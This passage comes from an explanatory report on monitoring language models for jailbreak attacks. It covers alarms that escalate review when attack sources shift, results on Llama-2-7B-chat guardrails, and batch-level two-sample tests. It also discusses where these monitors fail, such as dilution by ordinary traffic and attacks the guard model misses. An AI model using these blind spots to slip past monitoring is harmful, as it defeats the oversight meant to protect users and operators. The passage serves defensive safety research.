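Qian and colleagues also tested whether the alarms help existing defences. They replayed stored attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat in streams of 80 prompts whose source changed halfway through. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt, for example to a stricter review. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each system intercepted, assuming that escalation always prevents a harmful reply.

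| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

Persist-3 added 7.4 and 7.0 percentage points, and SR-DKW added 10.0 and 9.6. Adding an alarm cannot reduce the number of interceptions, so the gains have to justify the extra escalations. With Persist-3, every 100 extra escalations stopped five to seven attacks that would have succeeded. Most of the other escalations were for attack prompts that would have failed anyway.

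The researchers also tried averaging each guardrail's own risk score over ten prompts, which stopped no additional attacks. This suggests that comparing prompts with known sources helps, but the simple average was at a disadvantage because the researchers held it to stricter limits on false alarms than Persist-3 met in this test.

The main obstacle to using Persist-3 on live traffic is that the experiments contain no ordinary requests. A request for a lentil soup recipe probably fits none of the known attack sources, so a stream of harmless requests could look like a new attack. An operator could run Persist-3 only on requests that a guard model has flagged, but most flags are false when harm is rare, and new attacks that the guard model misses would never reach Persist-3.

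Adding ordinary traffic as another known source might help, but requests from many users arrive mixed together. A window with six ordinary requests and four known attacks might fit neither source. In a test where new and known attack sources alternated, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the new source's runs when each run had 12 prompts, but in 8% when each had three. Tracking each account separately would keep different users' requests apart, but few accounts would send 12 attack prompts.

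### Testing whole batches of traffic

Batch-level tests compare incoming prompts with ordinary traffic instead of known attacks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes comparing the numbers a language model computes internally for a batch of incoming prompts with those for an attack-free reference set. The test also identifies which features of those numbers differ, so a reviewer can see what triggered it. On a collection of jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

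According to the abstract, ordinary traffic heavily dilutes the attacks, which is also a problem for T3's batch statistics. Larger batches help. Suppose a feature appears in 1% of ordinary requests and in every attack, and 1 request in 1,000 is an attack. A batch of 10,000 requests would contain about 110 with the feature instead of 100, an increase within normal random variation. A batch of a million would contain about 10,990 instead of 10,000, an increase of ten standard deviations.

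But a large batch also makes harmless changes easy to detect. If a news story raised the share of ordinary requests with this feature from 1% to 1.1%, the count would rise by about as much as it did with the attacks. The test shows only that traffic has changed, so people still have to find out why.

An alarm from a batch test or from Persist-3 doesn't restore coverage. After reviewers confirm a new source of attacks, the operator can add it to the known sources and use Yang and Jin's method on the larger collection. Qian and colleagues prove that coverage then extends to the new source if the operator calibrates on fresh examples rather than the prompts that triggered the alarm, but they haven't tested this step.
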